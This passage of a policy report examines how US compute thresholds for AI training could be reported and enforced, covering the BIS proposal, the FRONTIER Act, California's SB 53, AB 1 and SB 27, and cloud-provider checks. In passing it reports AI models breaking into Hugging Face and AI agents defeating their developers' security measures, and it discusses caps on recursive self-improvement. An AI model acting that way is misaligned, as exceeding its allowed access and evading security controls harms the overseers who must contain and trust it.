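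The proposal dropped the order's requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so it would cover more clusters. Suppose a company has 60,000 chips at each of two sites, joined by a fast enough network. Under the order, each site was a separate cluster below the reporting threshold. Under the proposal, the two sites would probably count as one cluster of 120,000 chips, which the company would have to report.

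BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in the formula 6 × P × D. Its measure of cluster speed excludes "sparsity", a feature that raises a chip's advertised speed by letting it skip some of the zeros in a calculation. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

However, the threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and the proposal did not say whether a model's successive runs counted together toward it. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could call them two runs and report neither, even though they totaled 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

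### Who would report, and when

The proposal covered "U.S. persons", which meant citizens and permanent residents, any entity organised under American law, and any individual located in the United States. This included universities and research centres. When it published the proposal, BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, were above the thresholds. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15, which is very little for a company running 100,000 chips.

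Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. In each one, the company had to list any run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. A run planned well in advance would therefore appear in two notices before it started.

BIS would then send questions about the company's training plans, its protection of the weights, its red-team results and other safety or national security matters. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification, with extensions available. These periods add up to 51 days, not counting the time BIS would need. In 51 days, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The proposal was a way of collecting information, and it did not make developers wait for BIS to finish or let BIS refuse permission. A cap would need a rule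 that no large run may start until the enforcer has accepted the plan.

The listed topics also left out the location and speed of clusters, although the order required both. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added questions about them. It could also have asked for each run's FLOP total and an officer's signature, which the proposal did not require.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS had already collected one set of reports. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed the order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The survey covered the information section 4.2 required. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have reported only additions and changes.

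The survey shows that an agency can write the questions and send them to the main developers within three months. It provides little evidence about whether the answers were accurate, because they are confidential by law and outsiders cannot compare them with what the companies have published since. BIS also chose the recipients, so a developer it had not heard of would not have received the survey.

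### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

Both the survey and the proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, require companies to keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony, as far as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly allows studies of how well American industry can support national defence. Earlier presidential and departmental orders had delegated these powers to BIS.

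BIS argued that AI models were becoming part of military aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defence. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build advanced models and whether those models were secure and reliable enough for military use. BIS said it asked about weapons and self-replication because the government also had to prepare for enemies using such models against the United States.

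Critics of the Act object that presidents have stretched it well beyond its purpose. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, notes that Congress passed it during the Korean War to help the military replenish its forces quickly, and that some of its hundreds of uses since then have had less to do with defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, goes further, saying that presidents of both parties have used it as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention, relying on an ever wider idea of national defence. Neither criticism targets the AI reports specifically, but both are easy to apply to them, because a test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a biological weapon looks more like consumer safety regulation than a study of military supply.

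One reply is that Congress itself did much to broaden the law's reach. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* records that Congress has reauthorised the law dozens of times and broadened its definition of national defence. That definition now includes homeland security, which makes a question about biological weapons easier to defend.

BIS's case is strongest for asking who has large clusters and what they plan to build, which are the facts that matter most to a compute cap. These questions are close to an ordinary survey of industrial capacity, which BIS has long conducted under section 705. The section less clearly supports quarterly safety reports with no end date. However broadly a court read it, section 705 would let BIS obtain information but not forbid a training run, so a cap would need another legal basis, most likely a new statute.

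### Revocation and the Act's present status

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed both the instruction to collect reports and the order's thresholds. BIS had taken comments on its proposal until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final rule. A later president could order a similar survey without asking Congress, as long as the Defense Production Act was still in force.

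Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent sections, and section 705 is not among them. The Act reached its expiry date on 30 September 2025. Congress did not extend it until November, and then only to 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to the 2026 update of the same report. A reporting duty based on section 705 would have been open to challenge during the gap in 2025.

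The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it still had no Senate companion in August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). On 8 October, after the Defense Production Act's September expiry date, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the Act. This suggests that Congress extended the Act again, though refinery funding alone does not show whether section 705 is in force.

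The Trump administration has chosen voluntary cooperation instead. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified test of cyber capabilities, not training compute, will determine which models the order covers. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Because the review covers finished models, it would come too late to stop a training run from exceeding a cap.

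### What self-reporting would reveal and miss

If companies report honestly, a system like the one BIS proposed would give the government a list of the largest developers and clusters, several months' notice of most large runs, and a person at each company to question. Investigators could also compare the written reports with other records later. The system would have gaps when a company has a reason to withhold information or when its plans change.

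**Omitted runs.** A company that had filed a notice and then had nothing more to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. A company that had never filed would not have to send anything, so BIS could not tell whether it had no large runs or was hiding one. A cap would work better if everyone with, say, 16,000 of the example chips had to state each quarter that they had trained nothing above the reporting threshold. A company could still hide a run, but only by making a false statement, which is usually easier for prosecutors to prove than that the company knew it had to file.

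Suppose a company decides on 16 April, just after the April notice was due, to start a run on 100,000 chips on 20 April. The run reaches 10^26 FLOP on 19 May, but the next notice isn't due until 15 July, 57 days later. Even that notice might not include the run. BIS wrote in the explanation published with the proposal that companies would report activities from the past quarter as well as plans, but the rule's instructions for the notice covered only plans for the next six months.

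**Revised plans.** Developers often extend a run that is going well. A developer with 50,000 chips that planned a 46-day run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have nothing to report. Extending the run by 30% would add two weeks and bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and the whole run could fall between two quarterly reporting dates. The proposal would only require the developer to report the run later, but if the threshold were a cap, the developer would already have broken the law, perhaps without having planned to. The enforcer would therefore need both a reporting threshold below the cap and an update within days whenever a planned total rises.

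**Training abroad and subsidiaries.** The rule depended on who conducted the run, not where the chips were, so an American company could not avoid it just by renting chips in another country. The rule also expressly covered foreign branches, which are legally part of the same company. Its definition did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies organised under foreign law. If a foreign subsidiary conducted the run, its American parent could argue that it had nothing to report.

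The rule covered every American citizen, so an American engineer who conducted the run for the subsidiary might still have had a personal duty to report it. Individual employees' reports would be an odd way for the government to learn about a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A cap should apply to any run that a domestic company directs, pays for or gets the weights from, whichever subsidiary signs the contract for the chips.

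By contrast, a company organised abroad was not covered, even if it trained its model on chips in Texas, though its American subsidiaries were. The chips' owner would have to report the cluster if it was large enough, but not the training run.

Section 4.2 had no general exemption for military or intelligence work, although a neighbouring provision on safety guidelines excluded AI that forms part of a national security system. A contractor training a model for the Pentagon was subject to the same reporting rules as any other company. It was less clear whether a federal agency training its own model would have to report, since the proposal's definition of a U.S. person did not mention government bodies.

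Leaving out government projects matters little for a reporting scheme, because the government presumably knows about them already, but it matters more for a cap. If the cap exempts government work, officials have to know which chips are doing it, or a contractor could describe a commercial run as government work. An office with security clearance could check classified runs and give the ordinary enforcer only the number of chip-hours to subtract. If the cap does apply to the government, an agency in one department would have to police others with more money and more secrets, which is unlikely to work without a body independent of both.

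### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the main federal bill of 2026 with a compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It came out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader 269-page draft that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

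The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, which avoids the BIS proposal's ambiguity about separate runs. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model.

The bill uses compute to decide which developers have duties, but the duties themselves concern safety plans, audits and incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on its uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but the report need not include training compute. A frontier developer counts as "large" if, including affiliates, it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers must also register with the Commerce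 Department, giving their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the size of their training runs. Unlike the order, the bill does not require developers to report clusters.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the sponsors defend the spending test as a way to spare smaller companies. But a company can train a frontier model for much less than $1 billion. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million, so a developer could pay for several such runs without having to register. A start-up that spent $5 billion but had almost no revenue would not have to register either, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests. If either company kept its model for internal use, it would not have to publish a report before release, and the government might not learn of the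 run unless a serious incident occurred.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Under Executive Order 14110, the Secretary could have raised or lowered it. As algorithms improve, the government is at least as likely to need a lower threshold as a higher one.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), one provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify each order by the danger of the particular model, so the power could not serve as a general limit on compute. The government would also have to know about a training run in time to suspend it, and the executive order's reports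 were meant to provide that information.

### The prospects in Congress

On 9 September, the bill was still before the two House committees that had received it in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But on 16 September, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill, apparently this one, and said the vote might not come until next year (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026).

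Other AI bills were moving slowly too. Members had introduced dozens of them in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

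If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors name California's SB 53 in their summary as one of the laws it targets. A state limit on training compute is not among the listed duties, but the Act might still block the reports a state would need to enforce one.

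## California's thresholds and its proposed compute limits

California has regulated AI developers according to their training compute since January 2026, but it does not require them to report to the state how much they used. The current law, SB 53, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. On 7 December 2026, legislators proposed tougher rules, including a limit on how the largest developers divide their compute between kinds of work. That limit would be much harder to check than a cap on a single training run.

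### SB 1047's compute and cost tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models". A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted for inflation.

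The cost test made the bill's reach depend on prices. On the example chips from earlier sections, the bill would have covered a run of 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, when it costs $139 million, but not at $1.40, when it costs $97 million. Using 8-bit arithmetic would also lower the cost, to about $69 million even at $2 per chip-hour. As computation became cheaper, developers could have gone further above 10^26 before the bill applied to them. Developers would also have estimated the cost themselves, because the bill used the figure "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

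SB 1047 required a signed attestation, which SB 53 does not. A developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a covered model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, and again each year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign each statement and describe how they had checked compliance, including which materials they had reviewed. An officer who had listed those materials would have found it harder to claim ignorance if the statement proved false.

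But the statement covered safety duties and did not have to include a FLOP total. It would also have arrived after the main training run was over. Before training, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and send it to the Attorney General, with redactions if necessary. The state would then have known that a large run was coming, but not how large. A company that judged its model to be below the thresholds would have filed neither document.

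In his veto message, Newsom called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. He then convened a group of experts, and the legislature based SB 53 on their report.

### Who decides that SB 53 applies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not depend on cost. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

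Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

The transparency report has to include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. It does not have to include training compute, and the law does not otherwise require developers to give the state that figure. Developers do not have to register, so each one calculates its own training compute and decides whether the law applies. The Attorney General can contest that decision by suing, but the law has no procedure for designating a developer, whereas the European Commission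 can designate models below its threshold.

The definitions also leave a gap when two companies contribute to a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, so the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the company itself used or intends to use, and neither company used 10^26 FLOP. Read literally, the law therefore treats neither company as a frontier developer. A court might read it more broadly, since the legislature clearly meant to count the original run.

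### How the state would notice a mistaken exemption

A company with $800 million in revenue could use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on its largest model but count only 9.5 × 10^25, because it leaves out the compute that generated its reinforcement-learning rollouts. It would then conclude that SB 53 does not apply and publish nothing. An outsider could see that the documents were missing, but couldn't tell from that whether the company had miscounted or was really below the threshold.

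Outside estimates might raise enough suspicion to justify a letter from the Attorney General, but they would not prove a violation. Even Epoch AI's test-score method, with its average error, would give a range from about 5.5 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26 for this model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, relied on outside estimates when it wrote that only a few models exceeded 10^26.

An employee could settle the matter by reporting a violation, but SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the training logs might not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still applies.

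A model that the company keeps for internal use would be even harder to notice. The transparency report is due only when a model is released, so a smaller frontier developer with an unreleased model may have nothing to file unless an incident occurs.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. At $2 per chip-hour, the maximum is less than 1% of the cost of a run at the threshold. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but no stated fine. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's training-compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to publish a document.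 The company in the example could therefore owe a penalty even if its miscount was honest.

Some of these weaknesses come from amendments to the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes made to address opponents' concerns removed independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

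New York's RAISE Act likewise places duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53.

### The annual review and the November report

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. It must also consider federal and international thresholds. It can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

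No measure does well on all these criteria. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but outsiders can't see the total. Revenue is easier to verify but doesn't measure anything about a particular model. A test based on the number of chips a company owns or rents would probably be the easiest for outsiders to check, though it would cover companies that don't train models.

The department also has to keep the definition of a frontier model in line with the frontier of AI development, which may require lowering the compute threshold. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish says, they are not frontier models under SB 53, even though their developer is one of the largest. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats which companies the law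 should cover as a choice California still has to make during implementation.

In September, without waiting for the review, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) after reports of AI agents defeating their developers' security measures. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts. The state released it on 18 November.

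The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report's most novel proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would restrict a research method, and a company could reach it without training an unusually large model.

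### AB 1 and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, to strengthen SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside these companies.

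| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Cost of a run at the threshold, at $2 per chip-hour | $139 million | $139 million | $14 million |
| Financial test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for extra duties | Frontier research spending above $100 million a year, for the strongest duties |
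| Independent checks | Yearly audit | None required | State-assigned evaluators |

AB 1's lower threshold would cover many more of the models on Epoch AI's list. It would also make the largest developers' self-assessments more reliable. The example model from earlier sections is so close to SB 53's threshold that whether the law applies depends on the counting method, but no reasonable method would exempt it under AB 1. The close cases would instead involve companies with smaller models, and most of those companies would have less experience with regulation.

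Replacing revenue with research spending would also cover start-ups that spend heavily but sell little. The state would then need to know what each company counts as frontier research, and a company whose research spending is near $100 million would have a reason to book some of its costs elsewhere.

The embedded evaluators could do the most for compute enforcement. If they had access to training logs, they could compare a developer's compute total with its chip-hours during a run, instead of relying on a figure submitted afterwards. However, the state can assign evaluators only to companies it knows to be large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly considered itself exempt would have no evaluator to correct it. Lawmakers are also still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

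AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models before using them internally as well as before release, which would narrow SB 53's gap in oversight of unreleased models. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. The bill would make the state more likely to learn of a large model, but it would not prohibit training one.

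### SB 27 and limits on the use of compute

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit compute directly. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports showing how they divided their compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

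The bill would limit the share of compute that these companies can devote to building more capable systems. They would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, and it could require a minimum share for risk mitigation. Before taking such steps, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Mowshowitz adds that the bill could lead to absolute limits on how far capabilities advance.

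Accounts of the bill differ on which work the share limit would cover. Focal News describes a limit on recursive self-improvement, Data Governance Signal one on compute used to build more capable systems, and Mowshowitz one on AI research and development generally. These could be very different amounts of compute. When people design and train a more capable model, their work fits the last two descriptions. But under the strict definition in the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute, self-improvement means that AI does all of this work without human intervention. A company could then keep one human researcher involved and report a share of zero.

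### Why a share is harder to verify than a run

To check a cap on a single training run, an enforcer needs to identify the computation that went into one model. Most of the company's other work matters only if it is large enough to hide a forbidden run. For a share limit, someone has to classify every workload, because a thousand small experiments count as much as one large run of the same total size, and each hour moved out of research lowers the research share.

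Computer logs can record which chips a job used, for how long, and who started it, but usually not what the job was for. To find that out, an evaluator would have to read code and research plans or question staff. Even then, one project often has several purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A program that detects errors in AI-written code can serve as a safety monitor and later as the grader for the next coding model. Tests of a model's hacking ability can also become training exercises.

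Serving customers can also be hard to distinguish from research. According to the AI Security Institute, AI agents already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments for the companies that made them. An agent doing this work can run on the same chips and software as one answering a customer's question, so the two can look alike in the logs. Even if the agent's work is classified as research, it may not count as self-improvement. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to distinguish self-improvement from routine AI development.

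The regulator must also choose a unit for measuring research's share of compute. Suppose a company uses half its chip-hours for research at 40% utilisation and half for serving customers at 20%. Research then takes 50% of the chip-hours but 67% of the operations. The share also depends on whether the total includes idle chips. If 10% of capacity is idle, research that takes 38% of total capacity takes 42% of the capacity in use.

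Evaluators could save work by checking a random sample of chip-hours. If the true research share were about 40%, a sample of roughly 2,300 chip-hours would usually estimate it to within two percentage points, and 9,200 to within one. A larger sample would not settle disagreements about what a project is for, because evaluators would disagree about every hour of it.

### A 5% reclassification

Suppose a developer runs 200,000 of the example chips for a 30-day month, or 144 million chip-hours. The regulator allows at most 40% of those hours for research and development and requires at least 10% for risk mitigation. These percentages are illustrative.

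One of the developer's projects uses 5% of the month's compute to train a model, through reinforcement learning, to check its own work and admit uncertainty. The developer classifies the project as risk mitigation because the model makes fewer harmful mistakes. An evaluator finds that the model has also become much better at programming and classifies the project as research and development.

| | Developer's report | Evaluator's classification | Assumed rule |
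|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 38% | 43% | At most 40% |
| Risk mitigation | 12% | 7% | At least 10% |
| Serving customers | 50% | 50% | No limit |

It complies with both rules under the developer's classification and breaks both under the evaluator's. Dividing the project evenly wouldn't help, since research would take 40.5% and risk mitigation 9.5%. The disputed work took 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 FLOP, which is AB 1's threshold for a frontier model.

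The two sides can disagree even when the chip-hours are correct and both descriptions of the project are true. A prosecutor would find it hard to show that the developer's classification was false, let alone that an officer knew it was. Under a run cap, by contrast, the parties can at least agree on a fixed counting method before training begins.

Fixed categories would help here too, but they would affect what companies choose to do. The regulator could count all training that changes a general-purpose model's weights as research and development. Evaluators could apply this rule fairly easily, but safety training would then use up the research allowance, giving developers a reason to do less of it. A more generous rule would encourage developers to describe ordinary research as safety work, especially if they also had to meet a minimum share for risk mitigation. The regulator could instead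 have companies submit large mixed projects for classification in advance. This would prevent some disputes, but the regulator would need staff who understood the research well enough to classify it.

### What a share limit would restrict

A share limit avoids several problems with counting a training run. It doesn't matter whether a developer calls its pretraining and reinforcement learning one run or two, since both use research compute. Abandoned runs count in the month they happen, as do the small experiments that companies use to find better algorithms. A cap on individual runs would not cover those experiments, so a share limit is better targeted if the aim is to slow AI research as a whole.

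However, a percentage limit on research compute is a poor way to stop anyone from training a very large model. With a 40% limit, a developer that owned 250,000 of the example chips could use 100,000 of them for one run and reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If it doubled its fleet, it could finish in half the time without changing its research share. A monthly average would also let it use 80% of its compute for research for 15 days and none for the next 15. To prevent that, the regulator would have to set an absolute limit or check the share more often.

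A separate Senate package from the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium would remove arguments about percentages, but the state would still have to decide which research counts as self-improvement.

### Support and objections

Bonta, whose office sued OpenAI in November over its model testing, says California has a particular responsibility to act because the industry is based there. He doesn't expect Congress to pass similar legislation. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of AB 1 and SB 27, warned at the bills' launch that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe also supports both bills, based on what he has heard about them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hopes Google will support them.

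Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, provided that the legislature fixes some technical problems. He is more worried about SB 27 and would not have backed a bill like it a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If he is right, waiting for a well-tested way to classify compute could take too long. But his argument depends heavily on that timeline, because if progress is slower, California would have time to try out the monthly reports before attaching a limit to them.

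The common objection that AI regulation protects large companies from competition is weak against these two bills, since their main restrictions apply only to the largest developers. SB 27's fractional compute caps are easier to criticise. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of these caps, although he supports other parts of the bill. The classification problem partly supports his concern. Becker also said that the cost of independent evaluation is still unclear, and it could be high if evaluators have to understand the purpose of every research project.

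According to the Future of Privacy Forum, opponents of SB 1047 called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. They may raise the same objections to the emergency powers now under discussion, but the politics have changed since 2024. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra both support new rules. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Legislators may change the thresholds, the categories and the list of companies before any vote.

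## Using cloud providers to check on developers

Under the rules described so far, each developer counts its own compute. But when a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider keeps separate records for billing, and an enforcer could require the provider to report as well. The enforcer could then compare the two reports of the same training run, much as a tax office compares a worker's return with the employer's wage report.

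### What the second account adds

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which used 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP but reported 9.8 × 10^25, rented its 50,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, the true total took 73.6 million chip-hours, while the reported total would have taken 68.1 million. Even if someone deleted days of training from the developer's calculation, the provider's invoice would still include them. The developer would have to explain what else it did with the difference of about 5.5 million chip-hours, which cost $11 million at $2 an hour.

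The invoice would not expose every false figure. If the developer reported all its chip-hours but falsely gave its utilisation as 37%, its hours would still match the invoice. Nor can the enforcer calculate the total compute from the invoice alone, because the total also depends on utilisation. But once the provider has confirmed how many chips ran and for how long, there is much less left to dispute.

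A provider's report is probably most useful when the developer files nothing, because an invoice for 70 million chip-hours would at least show the enforcer which company to ask.

### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers check who their largest customers are. They modelled the scheme on the know-your-customer (KYC) duties that banks have under money-laundering law.

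Egan and Heim would set the scheme's threshold in total operations and review it regularly. They suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models at the time, so that only a handful of customers would be affected. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 14.6 million hours on the example chips. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could track a customer's total and start the checks before it reached the threshold. They would still have to assume a utilisation rate to convert chip-hours into operations, unless the rule stated the threshold in chip-hours for each type of chip.

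A customer near the threshold would have to prove that it was a registered company, name its directors and identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check the answers against government registers. It would also ask for a general description of what the compute was for, and look into the subtenants if the customer planned to sublet the chips.

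After that, the provider would keep records of every customer to which it had supplied or refused compute above the threshold. It would also watch for changes, such as a contract that grew well beyond the stated project, or a customer that had said it would run a finished model but seemed to be training one.

Providers would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs would include ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. This approach makes sense for finding foreign military buyers, one of the scheme's main purposes, but is much less suitable for a domestic cap, since the company most likely to exceed the cap may be a famous one with well-known investors. To enforce a cap, the government would need a report on every customer above the threshold.

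The last element is the provider's power to cut customers off. A chip seller can't take back a chip it has sold, but a cloud provider can suspend an account at any time. Under a cap, suspension could stop a training run before it reached the limit, if somebody was tracking the total compute used.

The history of banking suggests that providers might not carry out these duties just because the law requires it. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting and to more evasion by customers. Providers would therefore need to be checked too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system configurations.

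### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea beyond identity checks. It describes four roles for a cloud provider: securer (protecting models and data from theft), record keeper (storing information about who used what), verifier (checking customers' identities and some of their claims), and enforcer (restricting access for customers that break the rules).

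Record keeping and verification would help most in exposing a breach of a cap. A provider could compare a customer's declared training compute with the chip-hours the customer used, and report any mismatch to the government. Security also matters, though less obviously, because if a company stole a partly trained model and continued training it, the enforcer might never count the compute used before the theft.

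A provider responsible for enforcing the cap could shut down a lawful run if it overestimated a customer's utilisation. It would also have a strong reason to delay acting against a customer that might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It would be better for the provider to alert the enforcer and suspend the account only when ordered to, except perhaps when a customer refused to identify itself.

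### What a provider can observe

According to Heim and colleagues, providers can probably work out both the type of a large workload and how much compute it used without reading anything confidential. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, build on this work and sort the possible evidence by how closely it describes the customer's activity:

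| Evidence | What it shows | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and invoices | Customer, type and number of chips, hours | Yes |
| Cluster measurements | Speed of the links between machines, data sent in and out, energy use | Yes |
| Chip measurements | How busy the processors and memory were | Some providers collect it |
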